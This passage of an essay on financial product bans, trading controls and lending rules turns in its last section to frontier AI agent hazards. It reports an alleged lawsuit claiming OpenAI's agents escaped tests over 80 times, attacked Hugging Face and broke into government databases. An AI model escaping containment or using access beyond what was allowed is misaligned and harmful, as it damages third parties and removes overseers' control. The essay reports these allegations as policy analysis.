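### Three ways around the rules

The first way around the rules is to stop being a retail customer. EU law lets experienced customers ask to be treated as professionals, who can trade without the leverage limits. They must meet two of three tests: frequent large trades, a portfolio above €500,000 or a year in a relevant financial job. Frequent large trades count even if they lose money. ESMA found that the number of these professionals rose after the CFD limits began, and that some firms were advertising the option to retail customers. The number of professionals trading binary options also rose slightly, but ESMA considered it small compared with the previous number of retail customers.

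Customers can also move offshore. A non-EU firm may serve a European customer without a licence only if the customer approaches it on their own initiative. ESMA knew of foreign firms that were seeking European customers, and of European firms that offered to move accounts to a sister company abroad. Some respondents to its 2019 call for evidence said that trading with unregulated or non-EU firms had increased.

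Firms can also get around a restriction by selling a similar product that it does not cover. ESMA's limits did not cover turbo certificates, which are securities that offer leverage much as CFDs do. The FCA included such products in its rules because British CFD firms had said they would otherwise sell them. France's regulator, which had received few complaints about these products, objected to their inclusion, and Germany's, which lacked evidence of harm, did not support it. The Netherlands proposed its own restrictions on turbos in 2021, and Spain proposed extending its limits to other high-risk products in 2023, according to ESMA's *Product Intervention*.

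The scope of the ban was also hard to define. At its first renewal, ESMA exempted binary options that could not lose the customer money. It also exempted those that ran for at least 90 days, had an approved prospectus and left the seller with no stake in the outcome. ESMA recognised that a firm might abuse the second exemption by setting the price target so close to the current price that customers would still trade the product over short periods. The ban and the restriction on contracts for difference both prohibited deliberate circumvention, but a regulator relying on that clause would have to prove intent.

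### The rules in 2026

ESMA could impose such measures for only three months at a time. It let both lapse in July 2019, explaining that most national regulators had adopted permanent CFD rules at least as strict as its own (ESMA, 2019).

Supervising the legal CFD market still takes a lot of work. In Britain, 24 CFD firms have closed since 2025 amid an FCA crackdown on firms that abuse their authorisation, according to Investment Week's *FCA crackdown leads 24 CFD firms to cease operating since 2025* (2026). In Australia, ASIC announced this year that a review of the sector had led firms to refund nearly A$40 million. More than 38,000 investors received refunds averaging about A$1,000, and the review found widespread breaches of the CFD order, particularly through margin discounts, according to a RegAlert summary. In June an Australian court imposed penalties of A$300.2 million for misconduct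 by CFD issuers, the highest ever in an ASIC case, according to Carolino's *Federal Court sets $300.2m penalties in contracts-for-difference case* (2026).

The Australian order expires in May 2027 unless ASIC remakes it. *ASIC Proposes 10-Year CFD Order Extension to 2037* (Hobart, 2026) reports that ASIC wants to extend the order by ten years and broaden it to cover CFDs that settle in digital assets. Comments closed on 9 November. The expiry date, which the clozapine register lacked, has at least made ASIC re-examine the order, though the new order seems likely to be longer and broader.

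### When a ban is cheaper to enforce

A regulator can check the ban on binary options by looking at what a licensed firm sells. To check the CFD rules, it needs trading records that show whether the firm took enough margin for each asset, closed positions in time and calculated its published loss rate correctly. Europe's first reviews found few breaches of either measure. The Australian review found widespread breaches of the CFD conditions more than four years after they took effect. No regulator has published what it spent enforcing each measure, but the ban very probably costs less per firm to enforce.

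This advantage depends on the product. Binary options were easy to recognise and had few legitimate uses, so ESMA needed only narrow exemptions. A ban on CFDs would have required exceptions for customers with good reasons to use them, and checking who qualified could have taken as much work as checking the safeguards. A ban also does little to stop unlicensed offshore sellers, who ignore bans and safeguards alike, and it may send them customers who would have accepted a safer legal version.

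These rules govern which products a firm may sell to willing buyers, not automated decisions. The CFD rules even require firms to close losing positions, which software normally does without anyone's approval. A ban on binary options is easier to enforce than a ban on solely automated decisions, because anyone can see that a firm is selling binary options, but a refused borrower cannot see whether a person or a program made the decision. To enforce a ban on solely automated decisions, a regulator has to find out what the firm's reviewers actually did, as the courts did with Uber's. Enforcing a safeguard takes much the same internal records, so a ban on automated decisions has little of the cost advantage that the binary options ban had.

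## Automated trading and bank models

Financial regulators let software buy and sell shares without a person approving each order, and they have little choice. By 2010 a trading program could send more than 1,000 orders a second. At five seconds each, a person would need about 83 minutes to check 1,000 orders.

Regulators instead require firms to put automatic limits between the software and the market, test and monitor the software, and be able to stop it at once. These safeguards differ from those for hiring and lending because most of them take effect before the harm and do not depend on a victim's complaint.

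### Checks before an order reaches the market

Investors reach a stock exchange through brokers. By 2010 some American brokers were letting customers, such as hedge funds, send orders straight to exchanges under the broker's name without any checks. Traders called this "naked access", and by one estimate it made up 38% of daily share trading. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, calculated in *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) that a faulty program sending 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20, would place $720 million of orders in two minutes.

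That document introduced the Market Access Rule. A broker must now run automatic checks on every order before sending it to the market. The checks must block orders that would exceed a credit or capital limit, that have an implausible price or size, or that look like duplicates. The broker generally has to control these checks itself rather than rely on a customer's assurances. It must also review them every year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply with the rule. The rule therefore bans naked access but allows automated trading.

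The EU's rules, which have applied since January 2018 as part of a law called MiFID II, deal more directly with the software. A firm must tell its regulator that it trades by algorithm, test its programs away from the live market and assess its systems every year. Its monitoring must raise an alert within five seconds of a problem, and it must have a "kill functionality" that can cancel all its outstanding orders at once. Britain kept similar rules after Brexit. The American rule does not mention testing or an off switch, although the SEC later treated both as part of a broker's general duty to manage risk.

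The SEC expected the checks to cost an average broker about $83,000 to set up and $82,000 a year to run, or roughly $114 million and $113 million across 1,375 brokers. Firms that commented on the proposal gave much higher figures, from $500,000 to more than $2 million a year for technology alone. The SEC replied that its figure was an average and that most brokers already had similar controls. In the SEC's example, building a system from scratch cost about $270,000 and upgrading an existing one cost about $40,000.

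The SEC also warned that the checks would slow orders down, make shares harder to trade and raise trading costs. The checks did slow orders down, but Chakrabarty, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *Unfiltered Market Access and Liquidity*, found that shares became easier to trade and trading costs fell. This is probably because the delay drove out some strategies that relied on extreme speed. When news breaks, the fastest traders can buy from a dealer at the old price before the dealer updates it. Dealers charge everyone more to cover such losses, so they could charge less once the fastest traders slowed down.

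### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

The Market Access Rule had applied to Knight Capital for just over a year when the company's software ran out of control on 1 August 2012. Knight was one of the largest American brokers and handled about a tenth of trading in listed shares.

One of Knight's systems split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. The system still contained an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005 Knight moved the counter that stopped Power Peg once it had filled a customer's order, and did not retest the function. In July 2012 Knight wrote new code to replace Power Peg and reused Power Peg's on-off setting for it. A technician then copied the new code to only seven of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work.

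The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes what happened next.

| Time in New York | Events |
|---|---|
| 8:01 | Knight's system starts sending automatic emails about an error, "Power Peg disabled". Staff receive 97 before the market opens and act on none |
| 9:30 | The market opens. Seven servers work properly, but the eighth runs Power Peg and keeps sending orders for shares that customers have already received. Senior staff see a large position building up |
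| 9:30 to about 10:15 | Technicians look for the fault while the system keeps trading. They remove the new code from the seven working servers, which makes those servers run Power Peg too |
| About 10:15 | The orders stop |

Knight's system turned 212 small customer orders into 4 million trades, about 1,500 a second. The company ended up with $3.5 billion of unwanted shares, and it had sold another $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. Getting out of these positions cost more than $460 million, or about $10 million for each minute the system had run.

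Several fairly simple controls would have prevented most of this. Knight did not compare the orders leaving the system with the orders coming in, which would have exposed the fault almost immediately. The account where the unwanted shares piled up had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected that limit to anything that could block orders. At the day's average pace, the position would have passed $2 million in less than a second. Staff had a monitoring screen, but it did not show the limits or raise alerts, and fell behind when trading was heavy. Knight had no instructions on when to disconnect a faulty system, so its technicians tried to repair the system while it was losing money.

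Knight's managers thought the company was complying with the rule. Its compliance staff had listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked, but had not asked what would happen if the order system itself failed. The chief executive certified only that Knight had "processes" for complying, and did not notice the mistake. Knight had also missed a warning in October 2011, when it lost nearly $7.5 million after a trading desk mistakenly used test data in the live market. It fixed that problem without checking whether its other systems could send mistaken orders.

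Approval before use would probably not have caught the fault either. A regulator examining the new code would have found it sound, because the mistake was in copying it to the servers. But an inspector who asked for Knight's written procedure for installing code would have found that there was none for this system.

Fourteen months after the incident, the SEC announced a $12 million penalty against Knight, the first under the Market Access Rule (SEC, 2013). The penalty was 2.6% of what Knight had already lost. Within a year of the incident, Knight's parent company had combined with a rival, GETCO. Other brokers therefore had far more reason to fear such a loss than such a fine. The incident also harmed some investors. In 37 stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half the trading, so some investors bought or sold at bad prices, while others got better prices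 than they otherwise would have.

### Citigroup's $444 billion order

Citigroup had more controls than Knight, and they stopped most of a much larger mistake. On 2 May 2022 a trader in London meant to sell $58 million of shares and accidentally created an order for $444 billion, according to the FCA. Citigroup's controls blocked $255 billion of it. The other $189 billion went to an algorithm designed to sell gradually over the rest of the day. The algorithm had sold $1.4 billion, about 24 times the intended amount, before the trader cancelled the order. Several European share indices dropped briefly that morning.

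The controls failed because they dealt with parts of the order separately. Citigroup had no absolute limit that would have rejected the whole order, and the trader could dismiss the pop-up warnings without reading them all. The algorithm's slow pace acted as a safeguard by giving the trader time to cancel. The trader would have had far less time if the algorithm had traded as fast as Knight's system.

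The FCA fined Citigroup £27.8 million, and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises the soundness of British banks, fined it £33.9 million. Foot Anstey's *Enforcement Watch* explains that these amounts include a 30% discount for settling. Without the discount, the fines would have totalled about £88 million. Even with it, Citigroup paid roughly six times as much as Knight. According to Financial Institutions News' *FCA and PRA fine £60m for failures in trading systems and controls* (2024), the regulators were punishing weak controls that dated back to April 2018 as well as the results of one morning's trading.

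The action against Citigroup was the PRA's first under its algorithmic trading rules, according to 11KBW (2024), the chambers of a barrister who advised the regulator. In lending, so few cases might mean that regulators were missing violations. Trading regulators are less likely to miss a serious failure, because a huge mistaken order moves prices in public within minutes. They could still miss weak controls that have not yet caused an accident, and Citigroup's controls had been inadequate for four years.

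### The short-selling bans of 2008

Regulators have also used prohibitions in the stock market. A short seller borrows a share and sells it, hoping to buy it back for less and keep the difference. When bank shares collapsed in 2008, regulators feared that short selling was making the panic worse, and most regulators around the world banned or restricted it. The bans applied to both people and software.

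Countries imposed and lifted their short-selling bans on different dates and often applied them to different shares. Beber and Pagano (2011), in *Short-Selling Bans around the World*, used these differences to compare shares under a ban with similar shares outside one. They found that the bans made shares harder to trade, especially those of small companies and those without listed options, which give investors another way to bet on a fall. Prices also took longer to reflect new information, particularly in falling markets, when investors most needed to know which banks were in trouble.

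The bans also failed in their main purpose, which was to support share prices, except possibly those of American financial companies. That exception is doubtful because the US government announced its bank rescue plan at about the same time as the ban. Shares added to the American ban later got no such boost.

This is fairly strong evidence against these bans, although regulators tended to ban short selling where shares were already in trouble, and matching similar shares cannot fully correct for that. The bans also did more unintended harm than the ban on binary options, because short sellers help to expose overvalued companies, while binary options have few legitimate uses. Several countries in continental Europe banned short selling again in 2020, when share prices fell during the pandemic. They may have done so despite the evidence because a ban is quick to announce and shows that officials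 are doing something.

### Telling borrowers why they were refused

American law requires a lender to explain why it refused credit, but does not require a person to review each application. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its regulations, a lender must generally notify a consumer of its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. If the lender refuses credit, the notice must give the specific main reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. Saying that the applicant's score was too low is not enough.

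With a simple scoring system, a lender can find the reasons for refusing an applicant by comparing her with people who only just qualified. Suppose the pass mark is 620 points and she scores 575. Compared with people who just passed, she scored 30 points lower for high card balances, 20 lower for a short credit history, and 5 higher for steady employment. The lender would give her the balances and the credit history as the reasons. In a more complex model, the effect of a high balance may depend on her income, her age and dozens of other facts. There is no single correct way to divide the 45-point shortfall among these facts, so two reasonable methods can produce different reasons.

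This duty has an advantage over the European and British rules on automated decisions because it applies whether a person or a program refused the loan, so a regulator does not have to investigate how much an employee contributed. Knowing the reasons, the applicant can also correct a mistake in her records or pay down her credit cards. But the reasons, like Colorado's explanations, cover only her own case.

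### Guidance on testing bank models

For 15 years American bank supervisors relied on a document called SR 11-7 to make banks check their models. The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued it in April 2011. They asked banks to have qualified people, independent of a model's developers, examine its design, monitor it in use and compare its predictions with what happened. If a model predicted that 3% of borrowers would default and 5% did, they expected the bank to find out why and correct the model.

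SR 11-7 was guidance, not law, but banks had reason to treat it as binding because their supervisors used it in inspections. *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion piece in American Banker, points out that the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, found that the guidance was in effect a rule.

The supervisors replaced it on 17 April 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) keeps most of the principles but is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It states that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism", although supervisors can still act if poor control of a model leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. Banks should normally validate a model before using it, but may use it sooner if they have an urgent business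 need and take extra care.

A footnote in the guidance excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance therefore covers an ordinary statistical model that scores applicants, but not an AI agent that reads applicants' bank statements and decides. Under the footnote, banks should rely on their own risk management for such systems. The OCC also withdrew its 1997 guidance on credit scoring models.

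The old guidance seems to have burdened some banks more than supervisors intended. Before the revision, the OCC told small banks that they did not need to validate every model each year, to correct what it called misinterpretations, according to FindKnowDo's *OCC Updates Exam Policies to Reduce Burdens for Community Banks*. The effect on lending is harder to isolate because SR 11-7 was issued while banks were also adapting to tougher rules after the 2008 crisis. Researchers may be able to test it better by comparing changes in model errors and loan losses at banks just below the new $30 billion threshold, where the guidance now largely does not apply, with changes at banks just above it.

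The OCC partly filled the gap on AI in November 2026 with a framework for its bank examiners. OCC (2026) calls the technology "Super Intelligence", following an executive order, but applies the term to everything previously called AI. Its main principle, a sensible one, is that examiners should look at what a system can do and what happens if it fails, not at how advanced it is, because a simple program that can move money may be more dangerous than a sophisticated one that only drafts memos.

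The framework discusses human approval, live monitoring and ways to suspend an agent and recover from its mistakes. But it mostly describes what a bank "may" do and creates no enforceable requirements, according to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). Existing laws still apply, so a bank whose agent refuses a loan must give the reasons. Binding rules could follow. The Daily Record (2026) reported in June that the supervisors were examining banks' use of AI more closely and planned to formally request information about it.

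### Why these safeguards suit trading better than lending

The Market Access Rule puts its duties on brokers, because orders have to pass through them. The SEC can therefore supervise about 1,375 firms instead of every investor with a trading program. Brokers must be registered, and the SEC can suspend or revoke their registration, so a broker that ignores the rule risks its whole business. Banks also need licences, but an employer that uses software to reject applicants does not need a licence to hire.

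Trading firms keep detailed records of every order, which allowed the SEC to establish that the fault at Knight began on one server and involved 212 customer orders. Uber's drivers, by contrast, had to go to court for comparable information.

The operator also pays for many of its own mistakes. If Knight had a 1-in-500 chance each year of losing $460 million, its expected loss was $920,000 a year, about 11 times what the SEC estimated an average broker would spend on controls. Knight still did not install them, probably because managers easily ignore a disaster that has not happened yet. Self-interest was not enough, but it did give Knight a reason to do what the rule required. A bank that wrongly refuses a sound borrower loses only the profit on one loan, so it has much less reason to look for such mistakes.

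Stopping a trading program is usually safe, because a firm that sends no orders creates no new unwanted positions. If Knight had disconnected its system after five minutes, it might have lost about $50 million instead of $460 million. Switching off a bank's scoring software also stops its mistakes, but it leaves every applicant waiting for a decision. The bank can keep the software off for more than a few hours only if it still employs enough underwriters to take over.

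## Banning, testing and correcting when the harm is uncertain

A regulator can ban a product, test it first, or allow it while watching for harm. Economists have used simple models to work out how this choice should depend on how quickly the harm can be stopped and whether it can be undone. A broker can switch off a faulty trading program within minutes, for example, but the birth defects that thalidomide caused were permanent.

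### Safety rules and liability

A government could set no rules in advance and make companies pay for the harm they cause. Shavell (1983) compared this with a safety standard that every company must meet before it may operate, in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*. In the model, companies can spend money on care to make an accident less likely, and those that could do more harm should spend more. Each company knows how much harm it could do, but the regulator knows only the average and so must set one standard for all. Low-risk companies then spend too much on care and high-risk companies too little.

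Liability avoids this problem because each company acts on what it knows about its own risk. But a company will spend too little on safety if its victims might not sue, or if the damages could exceed everything it owns. Shavell illustrates this with accidents that cause between $10,000 and $100,000 of harm.

| Company's assets | Chance of a lawsuit | Better if used alone | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
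| $80,000 | 90% | Liability | Liability plus a standard of $70 of care |
| $70,000 | 65% | Liability | Liability plus a standard of $76 of care |
| $60,000 | 50% | Safety standard | A standard of $86 of care; liability adds nothing |

The amounts are small because, in this example, spending $86 on care cuts the chance of an accident to about 1 in 5,500. The best standard is lower in the first two cases because liability makes the riskier companies spend more than the standard requires.

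Automated lending probably resembles the last case. Refused borrowers rarely know enough to sue, so protection has to come mainly from a rule. But the model does not show whether that rule should be a prohibition or a set of safeguards, because the regulator in it never learns anything new about the risk.

### The value of waiting

Learning matters most when a decision cannot be undone. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) and separate work by Claude Henry that year examined choices such as whether to develop wild land. Both showed that a government that expects to learn more should be less willing to develop now, even if it is not averse to risk.

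Suppose a dam would bring a net benefit of 5 in the first period. In the second, the government learns how valuable the valley it would flood is, and the dam turns out to be worth either +20 (a 60% chance) or −20 (40%). Building now is worth 5 + 12 − 8 = 9 on average. If the government waits, it gives up the 5 but builds only if the dam is worth +20, which yields 12 on average. It should therefore wait, even though building now would also be profitable on average.

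If the government would learn nothing by waiting, a delayed dam would be worth only 4, so the chance to learn is worth 8. Economists call this the quasi-option value. According to the OECD, it arises only when a decision combines uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn. If the government could remove the dam for free, it should build at once, because it would collect the first 5 and still avoid the loss.

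Precautions can also cause irreversible losses. A start-up that closes during a ban may never reopen, and a company cannot recover what it spent on testing equipment if the danger turns out not to exist.

The prospect of learning more about a harm can justify either more or less caution now. Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000), in *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, considered products whose harm builds up with total use, as with greenhouse gases. If scientists will soon discover how dangerous the product is, society can cut back later if it needs to, which is a reason to use more now. But society may also take more risk later in response to what scientists find, which is a reason to leave a margin of safety now.

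Gollier and colleagues found that the second effect wins only if "prudence" is more than twice "risk aversion". Risk aversion measures how much people dislike gambles, and prudence measures how much they save when their future becomes riskier. If *v* is the benefit people get from consumption, the condition is:

−v‴/v″ > 2 × (−v″/v′)

For one common family of preferences, the prospect of learning more is a reason to use less of a product now only for people who would gladly accept a coin toss that either doubles or halves their consumption. Most people would probably refuse, and for them it is a reason to use more now. The result is much the same when society cannot reverse the harm. Gollier and Treich later concluded that the advice to preserve flexibility under uncertainty has "a weak economic basis" because of such competing effects. A regulator therefore cannot justify delaying a product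 only by arguing that scientists will know more next year.

### A worked example

In a two-period example that combines these considerations, a new system is harmful with probability *p*. A good system yields *g* in each period of use, and a harmful one loses *H*.

Under approval before use, nobody uses the system in the first period, while the regulator tests it. The test catches a harmful system with probability *t* and never rejects a good one. On average, this is worth:

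approval = (1 − p)g − p(1 − t)H

Under safeguards, people use the system at once. A good system yields *g* twice. A harmful one loses *H* in the first period and again in the second, unless the safeguards end the harm, which they do with probability *d*:

safeguards = 2(1 − p)g − pH − p(1 − d)H

Subtracting the first from the second gives the advantage of safeguards:

safeguards − approval = (1 − p)g − pH(1 − d + t)

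The term (1 − p)g is the period of benefits lost under approval. The rest is the extra harm under safeguards, which is one full period of harm, plus the harm that continues when correction fails (1 − d), minus the harm that occurs under approval when the test fails (1 − t). The total is 1 − d + t.

The table shows how large *H* can be before approval becomes the better choice, if *g* is 10.

| Chance the system is harmful (*p*) | Share of harmful systems the test catches (*t*) | Chance that safeguards end the harm (*d*) | Safeguards win while *H* is below |
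|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100% | 90% | 82 |
| 10% | 100% | 0% | 45 |
| 10% | 50% | 90% | 150 |
| 1% | 100% | 90% | 900 |
| 30% | 100% | 90% | 21 |

In the first case, safeguards do better than even a perfect test unless the loss from a harmful system is more than about eight times the gain from a good one. This is because nine in ten systems are good, and requiring approval delays all of them.

If nobody can undo the harm, the limit falls to 45, because a harmful system does damage in both periods. The same is true if the harm is reversible but nobody notices it. A wrongly refused loan is much easier to put right than a birth defect, but a safeguard that relies on borrowers to complain may correct few wrong refusals.

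If the test catches only half of the harmful systems, the limit rises to 150 because approval is worth less. With a loss of 100, the value of approval drops from 9 to 4, while safeguards are still worth 7. If the loss is above 180, both have negative value and the regulator should ban the system outright. A poor test can therefore strengthen the case for safeguards or for a ban, depending on the size of the loss.

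The limit is most sensitive to the chance that the system is harmful, falling from 900 to about 21 as that chance rises from 1% to 30%. At 1%, approval would delay 99 good systems to stop one bad one, while at 30% it would delay only 70 to stop 30. A regulator that thinks 1% and 30% are equally likely should use their average, 15.5%, which gives a limit of about 50. This is much closer to 21 than to 900, so a regulator unsure of the risk should act much more like one that thinks it is high.

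### How fast to adopt a risky technology

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models adoption over time, so it can show how quickly a technology should spread, which a two-period model cannot. Each industry can switch to a new technology that improves faster than the old one but may cause a disaster. If the disaster happens, some industries cannot switch back, and the damage is larger the more capable the technology has become. Each year without a disaster makes one seem less likely, so in the model industries should adopt gradually, starting with those where the damage would be smallest.

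In their numerical example, the chance that the technology is disastrous starts at 20%, and a disaster, if there is one, takes 20 years on average to appear. After 20 years without a disaster, the estimated chance would be about 8%. The damage in each industry is one to five times its output, and half of the industries using the technology cannot switch back. If the new technology improves output by 0.6 percentage points a year more than the old one does, all industries should have adopted it after about 40 years. If the advantage is 1.8 points, full adoption should take almost 60 years.

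Faster improvement in a technology can justify slower adoption. It makes a disaster worse, and it shifts more of the technology's total benefit into the distant future, so a short delay sacrifices relatively little of that benefit. If the damage would be smaller than the technology's output, faster improvement instead justifies faster adoption.

The dates depend heavily on the chosen numbers. The new technology starts out no better than the old one, so waiting loses nothing at first. Future values are discounted at 4% a year, and in the faster case the technology grows at 3.8%, so damage in the distant future counts almost as much as damage today. Damage of 1 a year has a present value of about 71 if it grows at 2.6% forever, and 500 if it grows at 3.8%. I would therefore trust the argument for gradual adoption more than the estimates of 40 or 60 years.

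Companies that bear only part of the damage will adopt the technology too early, and perhaps in the wrong order across industries. For example, a social media company might profit from AI-generated disinformation that harms democracy. A uniform tax on the technology would slow adoption everywhere but could not correct the order. Acemoglu and Lensman show that a regulator can improve on free adoption by temporarily banning the technology in the most dangerous industries and leaving the others free to choose. They also note that faster adoption can be best if regulation prevents misuse.

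### When waiting teaches nothing

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, society learns about the danger at the same speed whether or not anyone uses the technology. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, assumes instead that harm appears only when the technology is used, and that wider use reveals it sooner. Under that assumption, a regulator learns nothing about the harm by delaying adoption.

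In the worked example, suppose the test catches nothing (*t* = 0), the loss is 120, the chance of harm is 10%, and safeguards end the harm nine times in ten. Immediate use loses 3 on average in the first period but gains 7.8 in the second, because most harmful systems are gone by then, for a total gain of 4.8. Waiting a period and then allowing the system loses 3 on average, and banning it gains nothing. Releasing a system can therefore be worthwhile even if it is expected to do more harm than good at first.

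This argument is much weaker when adoption cannot be reversed. Gans finds that a regulator who expects the technology to be beneficial should then adopt it more slowly than if no learning were possible. A slightly pessimistic regulator may still want limited use to find out whether the pessimism is justified.

The right assumption depends on the harm. Gans thinks testing beforehand works when a product behaves in use as it did in the test, as many physical products do. It works less well when people change their behaviour in response to the product. A trial of AI in one classroom might show that students cheat more, but not how schools would redesign their exams once every student had it.

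In practice, correction is often possible but expensive. A competition authority can break up a merged company, for instance, but by then the two businesses may share staff and computer systems. *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control* (Ottaviani and Wickelgren, 2024) studies such cases, where a regulator learns about an activity only after it starts. It shows that under some conditions the regulator should promise in advance not to reopen its decision.

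### Combining approval, withdrawal and liability

Regulators can also use several of these tools on the same product. *Regulation with Experimentation* (Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani, 2018) models a company that tests a product, launches it and may later withdraw it. At each stage, the decision depends on how likely the product is to be good. An ideal regulator might, for example, abandon testing if the chance fell to 20%, launch the product if it reached 80%, and withdraw it if it later fell to 40%. The company earns the same from a bad product as from a good one, so without regulation it would launch at once and never withdraw.

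The best mix of tools depends on how much of the product's benefit the company captures. If it captures all of it, full liability for harm is enough to give the company the right incentives. If much of the benefit goes to others, as with a vaccine that stops an epidemic, the company already has too little reason to develop the product, and liability would give it even less. In that case, the regulator should drop liability and make approval and withdrawal lenient to encourage testing. When the benefit to others is small, the regulator should set the same approval and withdrawal standards as the ideal regulator and add some liability, which discourages the company from spending too long testing products it should abandon.

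Liability and withdrawal affect a company's testing differently, even if both would remove a product at the same moment. Liability reduces the company's expected profit, which gives it less reason to test the product at all. A company that faces only the risk of withdrawal may test for longer before launch to make an early withdrawal less likely.

A lender probably captures much of the gain from better scoring software, so liability would be the better choice under this model. But the model assumes that a company with a bad product pays for the harm, and lenders mostly do not pay when their victims rarely sue. Gans's *Regulating the Direction of Innovation* also finds that liability often works better than restrictions imposed beforehand, depending on how large the harm could be.

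### Releasing to a few users first

Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, are less confident in liability, because they assume that developers expect less harm than the regulator does. A developer that thinks its system is safe will underestimate what it might have to pay. A tax set in advance could correct for this, but the regulator would need to know how optimistic each developer was, and developers could lower their tax by pretending to be worried.

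Guerreiro and colleagues propose that when the risk is uncertain enough, the regulator should limit the system to a test group and use the results to decide whether to approve or withdraw it. A cap on the number of users works whatever the developer believes. They cite Anthropic's restricted release of its Claude Mythos model in April 2026 as an example of a developer doing something similar voluntarily.

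A trial release can produce an average gain when approval and immediate release would both produce losses. In the earlier example, there is a 10% chance of harm, the loss would be 200, and the test catches half of harmful systems. Approval loses 1 on average, and immediate release with safeguards loses 4. If 5% of users try the system first and this reveals 90% of harmful systems, the average gain is about 6.5. If a trial this small reveals only half of them, the average loss is about 1.5.

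This calculation assumes that 5% of users suffer 5% of the harm. That is reasonable for a credit-scoring tool but not for a system that could help a single user attack a power grid. In Guerreiro and colleagues' model, the trial has no role if a release cannot be reversed, and the regulator should simply allow systems whose expected benefits exceed their expected harm.

The result also depends on judging every outcome by the regulator's beliefs. If the developers are right and the regulator is too fearful, the same policy will hold back good systems. The result therefore shows how a regulator can get the outcome it wants, but does not show that this outcome is the right one.

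### What the worked example leaves out

The example has only one developer. In a competitive market, a company that tests carefully may lose customers to one that does not. A prohibition that binds every company removes this pressure at home, but users may turn to an untested foreign system during the approval period. Waiting then prevents less harm than the formula implies.

The loss *H* includes harm to third parties, but the example leaves out who bears it. This matters when a company decides for itself whether to release a system. A company that bears only a fifth of the harm will prefer immediate release until the total loss reaches about 409, even though approval is better for society once the loss exceeds 82.

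Developers may also hide evidence. If they conceal half of what tests and monitoring would have revealed, *t* falls from 100% to 50% and *d* from 90% to 45%. The limit rises only from 82 to 86, because concealment weakens both designs by similar amounts. With a loss of 80, the value of approval falls from 9 to 5 and that of safeguards from 9.2 to 5.6. Concealment is therefore a better argument for independent testing and inspection than for either kind of rule.

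The formula also multiplies each loss by its probability. This makes sense for thousands of loans, where good and bad outcomes average out, but not for a loss from which society could never recover. Acemoglu and Lensman make the same simplification and acknowledge that allowing for people's dislike of risk could change the results substantially. Even if that dislike is ignored, the formula is hard to use when the possible loss is extreme. If the chance of harm is 1 in 1,000, the limit in the first case is about 9,000. Safeguards are then much better than prohibition if the worst loss is 1,000 and much worse if it is 100,000, so a regulator that cannot tell which figure is closer to the truth cannot use the formula to choose between them.

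## What is known about the hazards of frontier AI agents

A frontier AI agent is a system built on one of the most capable current models that uses tools to carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. A bank might use one to read a loan application, check the applicant's statements, decide on the loan and send the letter. To apply the worked example to such an agent, a regulator would need to know how likely it is to cause harm, whether tests would reveal the harm beforehand, whether anyone would notice it in time, and whether anyone could undo it. Researchers have good figures for some of this, mostly from coding agents, but very few for the worst hazards.

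### How fast agents are changing

Some of the best figures on speed come from OpenAI, which tracks how its own researchers use coding agents. It published the latest in November, in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the estimated share of tasks that agents completed without human help.

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
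|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

OpenAI cautioned that its researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to agents. If they had learned not to assign tasks that agents usually fail, the success rate would have risen even if the agents had not improved. The success rate also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs down to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

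People still correct agents often. In an earlier report from September, OpenAI found that over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the previous six months needed at least one human intervention. As agents finish more work unaided, people will have fewer chances to notice mistakes.

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, originally found that the length of task the best models could complete doubled every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). At that rate, task length would grow eightfold in a year, about the time the FDA takes to review a new drug. A regulator that took that long to review an agent would approve one far behind the best available by then.

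Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that METR's researchers also find these abilities harder to measure than before. Their update added tasks that require judgment, and models did much worse on them. METR staff asked models to design new tests of AI systems and considered none of the designs useful. These results matter for consequential decisions because deciding whether an applicant has a good excuse for a missed payment is more like those tasks than like writing code that a computer can check.

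### How often agents cause harm

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general sued OpenAI over agents that had escaped from its tests. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times. In the most serious known case, in July, hundreds of agents reached the public internet and spent about two and a half days attacking Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The complaint also describes break-ins at foreign government health databases and at OpenAI's own internal systems.

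OpenAI can still contest these allegations in court, though the count of 80 incidents reportedly came from the company itself. The public knew about only about a third of them, 28 according to Focal News' *California Sues OpenAI, Alleging 80+ Agent Escapes and Breaches at Government Agencies* (2026) and 27 according to Radar Digital's *California sues OpenAI over safety failures in AI agent tests* (2026). The complaint alleges that OpenAI refused to give the state detailed information about all of the incidents, so outsiders can't tell how many did damage.

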